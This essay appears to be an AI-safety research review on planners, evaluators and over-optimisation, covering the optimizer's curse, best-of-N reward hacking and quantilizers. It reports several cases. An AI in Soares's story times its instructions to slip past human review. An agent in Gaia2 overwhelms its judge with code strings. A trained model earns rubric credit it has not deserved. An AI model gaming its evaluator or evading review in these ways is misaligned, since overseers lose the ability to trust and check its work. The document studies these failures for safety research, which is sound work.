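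A commenter called Paul largely agreed with the article but took the problem as a reason to avoid systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. He thought "maximise X, except for these bad solutions" was so clearly unworkable that reasonable developers wouldn't build it. The author suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". The author expected that they will, and that Paul's preferred designs, which act on human approval, would end up doing so too.

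### Harmful plans from harmless steps

The remaining premise is about how much less useful a restriction makes the system. In Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), an AI helps to run a laboratory, and its developers have trained it to shut down any thought about deceiving them. People review its longer and more unusual instructions, which delays the work. The AI cannot think about evading review, but it can notice an unexplained delay and look for a pattern in it. When that line of thought keeps stalling, it tries a general technique that has worked elsewhere, restating the problem as an abstract graph with a goal to reach. It finds a solution and translates it back into a plan to send the instructions at a time and in an order that attract less scrutiny. Each step is a useful habit, and the trained filter flags none of them as deceptive.

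Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real systems to think quite differently. He argues more generally that deceiving the operators really would help the AI achieve its local aims, and that a system good at noticing useful facts could discover this in many ways. In his view, training it to avoid openly deceptive thoughts doesn't seriously reduce its usefulness, but training it not to recombine its methods in new ways would be "crippling".

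Filtering out single steps is a crude way to restrict plans. A planner with 1,000 available steps can form 10^30 ten-step plans, and banning 1% of the steps still leaves about 90% of them. Leaving only one plan in a million would require banning about three quarters of the steps, which would also remove most useful plans. A filter on whole plans could be far more selective, but it would have to judge what each combination of steps does, which would make it an evaluator.

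Restricting the proposer can prevent harm without losing useful plans if every harmful variant needs some step that the useful plans don't. A purchasing agent loses little if its ordering tool can bill only its own company, since buying supplies doesn't require much novelty. Restrictions on the form of the output can also leave plenty of room for invention. The theorem prover that Requena and colleagues built can submit only Lean code, but it still finds new proofs. The premise is strongest for open-ended work such as designing new technology, where nobody knows in advance which steps a good plan will need.

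Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, read a draft of the story and wondered why the AI would get around its filter through an abstract graph instead of in some more mundane way. Soares thought this was a fair question. Xu also said that people who hope to train honest AI mostly want it to report its own internal workings faithfully, which goes beyond penalising deception. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major labs who did propose just penalising deception. He expected shallow training in honest reporting to fail in a similar way as systems became more capable.

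### Leaving the execution to people

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised the possibility of avoiding the problem with a system that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. In a published discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, he described a planner that takes a goal and a real or hypothetical situation as input and outputs a plan. The planner reasons about how to reach goals but doesn't pursue any in the world.

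Yudkowsky granted that this might be somewhat safer, but argued that the danger comes from the structure of planning, not from any concern with the real world. He said that feeding the planner a real situation would therefore turn it into the dangerous system, and that a short command sending its output to something able to act would be enough. Ngo then suggested passing on only the broad outline of each plan, hoping to keep the part that cooperates with the people who carry it out and lose the part that works against them. He conceded that the two probably couldn't be separated, but thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and hoping to keep only its good parts.

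In another forum exchange about the same idea, a commenter argued that the people who act on the plans are part of the hardware that executes them. A plan can rely on the effect its wording will have on the reader. Human review adds a real check because the reviewer can refuse a plan, but it also makes the reviewer the evaluator. A persuasive description of a bad plan then exploits the reviewer's errors, just as an order for cheap stolen goods exploits the purchasing agent's score.

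### The counterfeit-money exchange

Two commenters on an alignment forum, here called the optimist and the pessimist, argued at length about whether a proposer would ever find such errors in its evaluator. Their example was an agent trained to earn money, whose evaluator credits counterfeit money as much as real money. The optimist doubted that the agent would turn to counterfeiting, while the pessimist expected it to.

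The optimist argues that the proposer learned in training to suggest plans that earn real money, and printing fake money takes different steps. The agent never counterfeited money in training, so the evaluator never rewarded it for doing so. After training, the agent will therefore come up with an honest plan first and choose it. The optimist compared this with drawing 10,000 pictures from a program that generates faces and keeping the five that a face detector scores highest. The detector might give absurdly high scores to some meaningless patterns, but the five pictures would still be faces, because the generator hardly ever makes such patterns.

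The pessimist agreed that choosing the best of 10,000 pictures of faces is safe if reaching a misleading picture takes more selection than this provides, which is less than 14 bits. But the pessimist thought a capable agent would compare several plans before acting and would think of plans nobody had shown it, as Nikola Tesla did with the three-phase motor. Some of these plans could be harmful, because a harmful plan can be close to an ordinary one, as a plan to print money is to a plan to open a print shop.

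The pessimist also argued that when the evaluator trains the proposer, the proposer picks up mistakes from the evaluator. If the evaluator overvalues blue diamonds, training pushes the proposer harder towards actions that obtain them, and the proposer comes to favour blueness in general. If it then finds a bucket of blue paint in a new place, it may start painting diamonds. The proposer won't copy every mistake, but the pessimist saw no reason to expect the proposer's own errors to cancel the evaluator's.

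The optimist replied that a proposer shaped by an evaluator's scores needn't be trying to obtain high scores. Alex Turner develops this distinction into a case against building agents that optimise a grader. The two did agree that if an agent weighs every possible future by its score, or comes close to doing so, its evaluator has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. The optimist thought such agents would be impractical, but the pessimist wasn't convinced.

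Each side is right about some systems. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed plans is to print money. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan will counterfeit about 0.1% of the time. An agent that compares 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of drawing at least one counterfeiting plan, and it will choose that plan if it scores highest. If the evaluator gives fake dollars the same credit as real ones, counterfeiting can score highest because printing can produce far more dollars than working. The blue-diamond argument about training requires the evaluator's mistake to affect scores on cases that come up in training. If the mistake concerns only fake money and fake money never comes up, training doesn't directly push the proposer towards counterfeiting. If training does sample counterfeiting plans, rewarding them makes them more common.

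### How many bits must a safe generator supply?

How much the proposer has to contribute depends on how rare good plans are and how often the evaluator lets bad ones through. For a verifier that accepts or rejects each plan,

(harmful plans per good plan, after checking) = (harmful plans per good plan, before checking) × (share of harmful plans accepted) / (share of good plans accepted)

Suppose a verifier accepts every good plan and one in every million harmful plans. If the proposer generates 100 harmful plans for each good one, the verifier accepts one harmful plan for every 10,000 good ones. If the proposer generates 10^50 harmful plans for each good one, as one commenter supposed, the verifier accepts 10^44 harmful plans for each good one. The proposer would then have to improve its odds of generating a good plan rather than a harmful one by a factor of 10^48, or about 160 bits, to match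 the first result with the same verifier.

With a filter of this kind, the bits from the proposer and the verifier add up, so either can make up for a shortfall in the other. That counts against the view that only the evaluator matters, but it leaves open where the proposer would get its bits. One participant in the discussion thought that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can train a system to produce good ones, by fitting a model to human judgements and then using it as a reward. On this account, it hardly matters whether good plans make up 1% of proposals or 0.00000001%, since finding one takes 7 bits in the first case and 33 in the second.

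Another commenter objected that people might need ten hours to judge each plan. At the lower rate, they would have to judge ten billion plans to expect one good one, which would take about 11 million years. The reply was that people can compare bad plans and reward the better ones. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, without waiting for a perfect one to appear by chance. The same participant guessed that there was a 50% chance that the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, and saw no reason for progress to stop after the first hundred bits.

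Comparisons help only if some failures are closer to success than others. The objector pointed to cryptographic hash functions, where a solution is easy to check but a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. Checking also provides limited information, at most 7 bits for a verifier that wrongly accepts one bad plan in 128. A second check adds more if it makes different mistakes, but it adds nothing against a misleading plan that both accept.

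### What the evaluator then has to get right

Relying on the evaluator alone is safe only if it ranks every harmful plan the search can reach below the best acceptable one. If it badly overrates one plan in a billion, a search through a trillion different plans will include about a thousand of them, and only one has to outscore the acceptable plans to be chosen. A stronger search makes the requirement harder to meet because it reaches more plans. In Arbital's story, jokes and help with the garbage scored highest at first, but heroin scored higher on the same measure once the system could consider more plans.

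All three essays behind the argument consider reducing that burden by limiting what the system can think of or propose. Arbital recommends that an AI work within categories of plans that people have approved, instead of all conceivable plans minus a list of forbidden ones. MIRI wants a mechanism that draws from a "much narrower space of plans" but is still powerful enough to be useful. Soares suggests that developers could build an AI for which deception isn't the best way to reach any of its aims, so that it could freely consider deception and correctly reject it. Or they could make sure that it never combines its methods into a deceptive plan, which he thinks is possible in principle, but only for people who understand its thinking very well. They would probably have to approve the subjects it may think about and have experts review its new combinations of ideas as they arise. In 2023,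 MIRI wrote that nobody could check whether a neural network keeps to approved subjects, and that no known line of research was close to making this possible.

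## What happens when search finds the evaluator's mistakes?

Search makes an evaluator's mistakes matter more, because the plan with the highest score is especially likely to be one that the evaluator overrates. Searching harder can still find better plans if very large errors are rare enough and no more common among bad plans than good ones. But if a few plans have enormous errors, or the largest errors fall on bad plans, the plan chosen after more search can be no better than the system's first suggestion, and sometimes worse.

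### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is correct on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan but is worth no more, so the evaluator overrates the chosen plan at least as much as the best one. If the scores are unbiased, the error on the best plan averages zero, so the error on the chosen plan averages zero or more.

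Suppose the purchasing agent's candidate plans are all equally good, and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $200. Smith and Winkler calculate that the top plan's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations among three plans and 1.54 among ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 standard deviations (about $500) among 100 plans and 3.85 (about $770) among 10,000.

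That slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) works out the worst case when we know only the standard deviation of the errors across the N candidates. The winner's error can exceed the average error by √(N − 1) standard deviations, which is about 10 at N = 100 and 100 at N = 10,000.

If the plans are equally good, the company loses nothing by picking an overrated one, though it will expect too much from it. The company can lose money when the agent compares the winning plan with another option, such as not ordering. Suppose every plan is $300 worse than not ordering, and the agent orders whenever a plan scores higher than not ordering. With one candidate, the evaluator's error is large enough to trigger an order about 7% of the time. With 100 candidates, at least one plan triggers an order 99.9% of the time.

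The evaluator's errors matter less when the plans differ more in true value. In a correction to their original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a gap of one standard deviation of the error, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and it is the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of three, the average shortfall is 0.07 standard deviations, and the chosen option is the best 98% of the time. Errors that all the options share also do less damage, because they don't change the ranking.

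Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and adjusting it towards what we expected before seeing it. If true worth and error both have a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, a score of 4 suggests a true worth of 2. Applying the same correction to every plan makes the expectations realistic but doesn't change which plan wins. The choice can change only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 5 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 suggests a true worth of only 1, so the plan that scored 4 is the better choice. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probability distributions. For a learned evaluator, that means knowing which of its scores are unreliable.

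### Light and heavy tails

Whether more search leads to better plans depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. An error distribution is *light-tailed* if large errors become rare at least as fast as some exponential function, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. About one in 32,000 is more than 4 standard deviations too high, and fewer than one in a quadrillion is more than 8. The errors are heavy-tailed if, for example, the share of plans with an error above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1. One plan in 16 then has an error above 4, and one in 64 has an error above 8.

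The table shows what best-of-N gains in these two cases. True worth is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it. The normal errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed figures are approximate.

| Candidates | Winner's average true worth, normal errors | Winner's average true worth, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
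| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, half of the winner's score is true worth and half is error, however many candidates there are. Adding candidates therefore increases both the overrating and the true worth. Tripling the size of the errors would cut the winner's worth to 0.8 at N = 100 and 1.2 at N = 10,000, so searching a hundred times as many candidates would still improve the winner, but only by 0.4.

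With heavy-tailed errors, the largest error among 10,000 plans is typically about 120, while the highest true worth is only about 4. The highest-scoring plan is therefore almost always the one with the largest error, and its true worth is close to that of a plan drawn at random. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 causes over-optimisation, in which the selected plan's score rises greatly while its true worth falls.

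Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true worth and X is an independent error, and study the average true worth of plans scoring above a threshold t. This model differs slightly from best-of-N, though drawing more candidates also raises the score a plan needs to win. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average worth returns to the average over all plans as t rises. If the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average worth grows without bound. They find similar results when training penalises departures from the proposer's prior.

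Under these assumptions, even with the worst kind of search, the average worth of the chosen plan only falls back to what the proposer would have produced without an evaluator. A proposer whose plans are mostly good therefore limits the damage. But this limit depends on the evaluator's errors being independent of a plan's true worth, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. The purchasing agent's evaluator most overrates the plans that make another firm pay, so selecting for large errors also selects for harmful plans.

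The researchers tested two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used one of the models to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A light-tailed score is evidence of a light-tailed error, but not proof.

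Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so they also used an automated attack that adjusts a text token by token to raise its reward. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own responses. The chat model would produce that exact text with a probability of about e^−1,340, which amounts to more than 1,900 bits of selection. No realistic best-of-N search would find it, but the attack could because it used the scores to guide each step.

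### When wrong answers have the more variable scores

Light tails don't guarantee that more search helps. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers questions that have right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, this depends mostly on the average scores of right and wrong answers, but with many it depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

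Suppose both groups of scores are normally distributed. Right answers have the higher average, μ_c, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w. The top score in each group grows roughly as its average plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n), so the wrong answers catch up at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. Then n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead, n* is about 7. A modest change in the spread of scores can therefore greatly reduce the number of answers that can be searched safely. Far beyond n*, accuracy tends to zero. In the second example, the evaluator would still score the right answer higher in 71% of random pairs, so a test that compares answers two at a time would not reveal this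 failure.

This result is compatible with Kwa and colleagues' theorem because the theorem assumes that the error's distribution does not depend on the plan's value, while Yano and colleagues let errors vary more on wrong answers. In their analysis, heavy-tailed scores do no harm if the right answers have the heavier upper tail.

They tested the idea by having six leading reward models score the responses that Brown and colleagues had collected for *Large Language Monkeys*, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose with N and then fell. The team also built a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling once the number of responses passes it. Where accuracy was falling, the rule gave better answers than using the full budget.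 It assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers, so it could make results worse if the evaluator scores wrong answers higher on average.

### Siren worlds and the first measurements

In an extreme thought experiment from 2014, people ask a hostile AI to design possible futures, then inspect the designs and choose the one they like best. The AI designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. The same failure can happen without a hostile designer. If a siren world is possible, a search through every possible future will include it, and it will do well on inspection. A *marketing world* scores highest because everything in it serves to impress the inspector, even if it conceals nothing terrible. Few good futures could compete with that. Adding a summary, an automatic check and a short human inspection would only make the search favour futures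 that pass all three.

The proposed remedy was to search less. A thousand random futures would hardly ever include a siren world, but they would rarely include a good one either. A better set might come from 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already consider important. These produce about 33 million futures, and people have reason to expect that some would be acceptable. This approach restricts the proposer because nobody can make the evaluator reliable over every possible future.

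*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. A "gold-standard" reward model took the place of human judges and labelled the data for training other reward models. When the researchers optimised against the trained models, the gold-standard score eventually fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. Larger language models gave better answers overall, but the gap between the trained model's score and the gold-standard score was about the same size, so a more capable proposer didn't protect against a flawed evaluator.

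### A robot with a faulty simulator

In that set-up, another learned model served as the ground truth. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controlled the error more closely. The proposer was π0.5, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs short sequences of robot actions. The tests, all in simulation, covered 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 60 cases in total. The robot had to grasp and place objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands.

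At each decision, π0.5 proposed up to 75 action sequences. The evaluator, which the paper calls a verifier, simulated five control steps of each sequence and gave it a numerical score. Half of the score depended on avoiding violations and half on progress with the task. The robot carried out the sequence with the highest score and then planned again. A perfect version of the evaluator used the same simulator as the test. Three faulty versions added errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. The faults affected only the scores, so any loss came from choosing the wrong sequence.

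| Evaluator | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Faulty, all three kinds together | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Errors in object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, search with a faulty evaluator was slightly better than no search, but it achieved only about half of the possible gain in safe completion and about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. Errors in the evaluator therefore hurt safety more than they hurt progress with the task. Even with the perfect evaluator, violations occurred in 4.5% of episodes. That evaluator looked only five steps ahead, and its scoring rule allowed enough progress to outweigh a predicted violation.

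Some large losses don't show up in the averages. In the hardest tasks involving people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results, to illustrate the effect, and each figure comes from only 50 episodes. With more runs, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%, while with the perfect evaluator it stayed above 80%. The average predicted score in this group also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so this isn't a textbook case of a score rising while true worth falls.

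The easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks come closer to that pattern. When object positions contained errors, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. The number of episodes completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. The accurate score barely moved, so the clearest finding is that almost none of the extra predicted reward was real.

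The researchers also counted the unsafe actions that the evaluator predicted to be safe. As N grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. A filter that removes only actions with a predicted violation can't remove these actions.

For both kinds of arm error, choosing randomly among the candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, worked better than always taking the top one. With the weak arm, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. Too much randomness removed most of the benefit. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress raised safe completion in the hardest human-related tasks to 86%, but the same method made results worse across the cases with a weak arm.

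### Accurate on the test set, wrong where the planner looks

Khattar and colleagues deliberately put errors into their evaluator, whereas Bakshi and Bose studied errors that arise when an evaluator learns from human comparisons. Bakshi and Bose's planner, which controlled simulated robots, started from a policy that copied demonstrations. It generated 256 noisy variations of the policy's next actions and averaged them, weighting each by its score. Searching harder meant giving more of the weight to the highest-scoring variations.

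In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of short clips without knowing their true scores, and an evaluator trained on these comparisons predicted held-out comparisons with 97% accuracy. The copied policy on its own opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but with hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and search cut the true return by 76%.

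The fault came from missing comparisons, because the person had been unable to choose a winner in 55 of the 300 pairs. When the researchers used true return to pick the winner in all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 random pairs made no difference, but when they removed the 55 close pairs instead, the search never opened the drawer. A planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends on the distinctions that people find hard to make.

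Ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal these mistakes. An evaluator trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons of the drawer task was 88% accurate on held-out data, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's candidates. In a walking task, another evaluator's correlation was only 0.08 on the recorded data but 0.66 on the planner's candidates. Developers therefore have to test an evaluator on the plans that the search will produce.

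Search doesn't always fail in this way. On the window-opening task, it improved results at every number of comparisons, where noise in the actions did little harm and the evaluator more than made up for it. With 2,000 computer-generated comparisons, hard search was useful on the drawer task but not on a plate-sliding task. Plain best-of-N also depended on the amount of data. On both the drawer and plate tasks, choosing among 16 or more candidates was worse than taking a single one with 500 comparisons, but with 2,000 best-of-N was better at every N tested. These results come from small networks and two human judges, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

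### Training the proposer on a grader's mistakes

In all of these robot experiments, the proposer stayed the same and the evaluator's errors affected one decision at a time. Training the proposer lets those errors accumulate, because it makes rewarded plans more common.

A team at Scale AI tracked this process by training a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model, the grader, marked which criteria each answer met. The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a check, three frontier models not used in the training applied the same rubrics.

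Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and measured the share that all three checking models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly gave credit in only about 10% of its medical judgements and 20% of its scientific ones. By the end, the model was mostly learning to earn credit it didn't deserve, often by meeting half of a two-part criterion or by mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the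 end. Each setting had only one main training run, though the medical result with the weak grader recurred in two larger models. The checking models can also make mistakes.

The strong grader reduced this problem, but the rubrics themselves were incomplete. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. Even a grader that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward an answer for adding more material.

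An agent can also learn to stop the judge from checking its work. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents that use simulated phone apps. Its verifier compares each action that changes something, such as sending a message, with a reference solution. Exact rules check details like the recipient, and a language model judges whether the text is equivalent. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as the reward in training, an agent learned to fill its final answers with increasingly complicated strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it pass answers that should have failed. The researchers added a check on the style of the text, and the exploit stopped. The published verifier agrees with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, compared with 72% for a language-model judge alone. The researchers could add the style check because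 they had noticed the strange answers, and an exploit that produced ordinary-looking answers would have been much harder to spot.

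## Does staying close to the proposer's prior protect against those mistakes?

Staying close to the proposer's prior protects a system from its evaluator's mistakes if the evaluator errs mostly on plans the proposer rarely suggests, and the proposer rarely suggests anything harmful. Experiments with MuZero support this idea, and a short theorem gives a guarantee. But the guarantee can weaken with each choice the system makes, and a proposer that learned by imitating people may give too much probability to actions those people would never take.

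### MuZero's errors on unfamiliar moves

MuZero plans inside a model of the game that it has learned, so errors in the model become errors in the scores. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, looked for the moves on which the model goes wrong. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From positions the agents reached in play, the researchers tried every possible sequence of the next eight moves in Cart Pole and the next four in the other games, and compared the reward the model predicted for each sequence with the reward the real game gave.

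The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to get stronger with training. The model learned only from games the agents played, so it had little data on moves they avoided. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

The researchers then tested how much this matters for planning. They replaced the proposer's prior with a uniform one, so that the search favoured no move, and ran the search with both the learned model and the real rules of the game. They also replaced MuZero's value network with scores from playing random moves inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. With the learned model and a uniform prior, the search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the real rules, and failed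 completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the proposer's prior, the search improved on the proposer's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

If the prior only saved time, running more simulations would make up for losing it. Extra simulations narrowed the gap between search with and without the prior when the search used the real rules, but the gap closed much more slowly with the learned model. He and colleagues suggest that the prior also keeps the search among moves that the model predicts well. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, they found that the model's prediction errors were smaller on the sequences of moves explored with the prior than on those explored without it.

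This is good evidence for a benefit missing from the argument for relying on the evaluator, but it comes from one algorithm and three games without randomness, and the direct check covers only one game at one stage of training. The protection also has the drawback that if the model undervalues a good but unfamiliar policy, more search inside the model won't reveal the mistake. A larger simulation budget gradually removes the protection, because the prior's weight in tree search fades as simulations accumulate.

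### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* presents the *quantilizer*, a selection rule whose limit doesn't fade in this way. MIRI research fellow Jessica Taylor proposed it. A quantilizer ranks plans by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the prior's probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks a random plan from the top 1%. With q = 1, it ignores the scores and follows the proposer. As q approaches 0, it comes to pick the highest-scoring plan in the prior's support.

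Let P(a) be the prior probability of plan a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer either drops a plan, which makes Q(a) zero, or keeps it and scales its probability up by at most 1/q. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now let C(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which can be any number from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all plans gives

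expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P

If the proposer suggests a harmful plan once in a million times and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks a harmful plan at most once in 10,000 times. This limit holds even if the evaluator gives its highest scores to the worst plans, and nobody has to know which plans are harmful or what the evaluator gets wrong.

Best-of-N has the same kind of limit, with N in place of 1/q. Since it picks any plan a with probability at most N · P(a), its expected harm is at most N times the proposer's. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but the quantilizer's picks score slightly higher on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, its pick averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm has a higher average score than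 the quantilizer.

A system can also combine the two and examine many plans without loosening the limit. If it draws 10,000 plans and picks at random among the 100 with the highest scores, each plan has at most a 1% chance of being picked, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single plan drawn from the proposer. Picking the highest-scoring plan instead would raise that limit to 10,000 times.

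The best q depends on what the scores might leave out. Suppose the savings from the purchasing agent's plans are normally distributed with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $200. Suppose one plan in a million leads to a $10 million loss that the score omits, which averages $10 per plan.

| q | Average saving according to the score | Largest possible hidden loss, on average | Guaranteed average saving |
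|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
| 0.5 | $160 | $20 | $140 |
| 0.1 | $351 | $100 | $251 |
| 0.01 | $533 | $1,000 | −$467 |

The hidden loss can grow in proportion to 1/q, while the saving grows more and more slowly. Past some point, further selection makes the guarantee worse, though actual results might still improve.

### Several choices in a row

The limit applies to one choice. Suppose a harmful course of action takes three steps, and the proposer suggests each step 1% of the time, so it suggests all three one time in a million. An agent that quantilizes once, over complete plans, with q = 0.01 will take this course at most one time in 10,000. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the factor becomes (1/q)³, which is a million, and the limit on the probability rises to 1, which gives no protection. The agent reaches this limit if the evaluator ranks the harmful step highest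 each time, because that step then makes up the entire top 1% and the agent always takes it.

A designer could spread one limit over all the steps. To keep the total factor at 100, an agent that makes three choices needs q = 0.22 for each. An agent that makes a hundred choices needs q = 0.95, which leaves the evaluator almost no influence on any single step. The alternative is to quantilize over whole courses of action, but then the agent has to compare complete plans, including its responses to whatever happens along the way.

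MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when typical actions under the prior already tend to have very good or very bad results. If 5% of the proposer's plans are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 puts no useful limit on the chance of harm, even for a single choice. *Quantilization*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

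### Carey's experiments

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives a better guarantee than taking the highest-scoring plan or imitating human demonstrations. The analysis divides a plan's true worth into its score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part isn't too bad on average in the demonstrations. If a plan can be much worse than its score but not much better, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If it can be much better but only somewhat worse, the best guarantee comes from either taking the highest-scoring plan or imitating the demonstrations. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation guarantees anything.

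The purchasing agent's evaluator is closest to the case that favours quantilizing, because a cheap order is more likely to lead to an unforeseen lawsuit than an unforeseen gain. The guarantee depends on choosing the plan at random. Carey notes that if a system instead subtracts a penalty for rarity from each score and picks the single best plan, the possible loss has no limit when there are very many plans, each with a tiny prior probability.

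Carey then tried quantilizers on three tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the car was supposed to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball used the game's own score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the designer wanted the player not to do this. People had recorded 901, 3,835 and 380 attempts at these tasks, respectively, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring ones.

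Conventional reinforcement learning exploited the score in every task. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill, its robot leaned over and fell, and its pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true results than these agents in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where the strictest one imitated the top 1% of attempts, or about 38 recordings. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

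The results are mixed and don't match the theory well. Video Pinball was the one task where the guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only lower a plan's worth, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. The theory assumes that a system can sample exactly from the top share of the prior, but these quantilizers had to learn to copy a limited number of recordings, which adds errors.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimiser?

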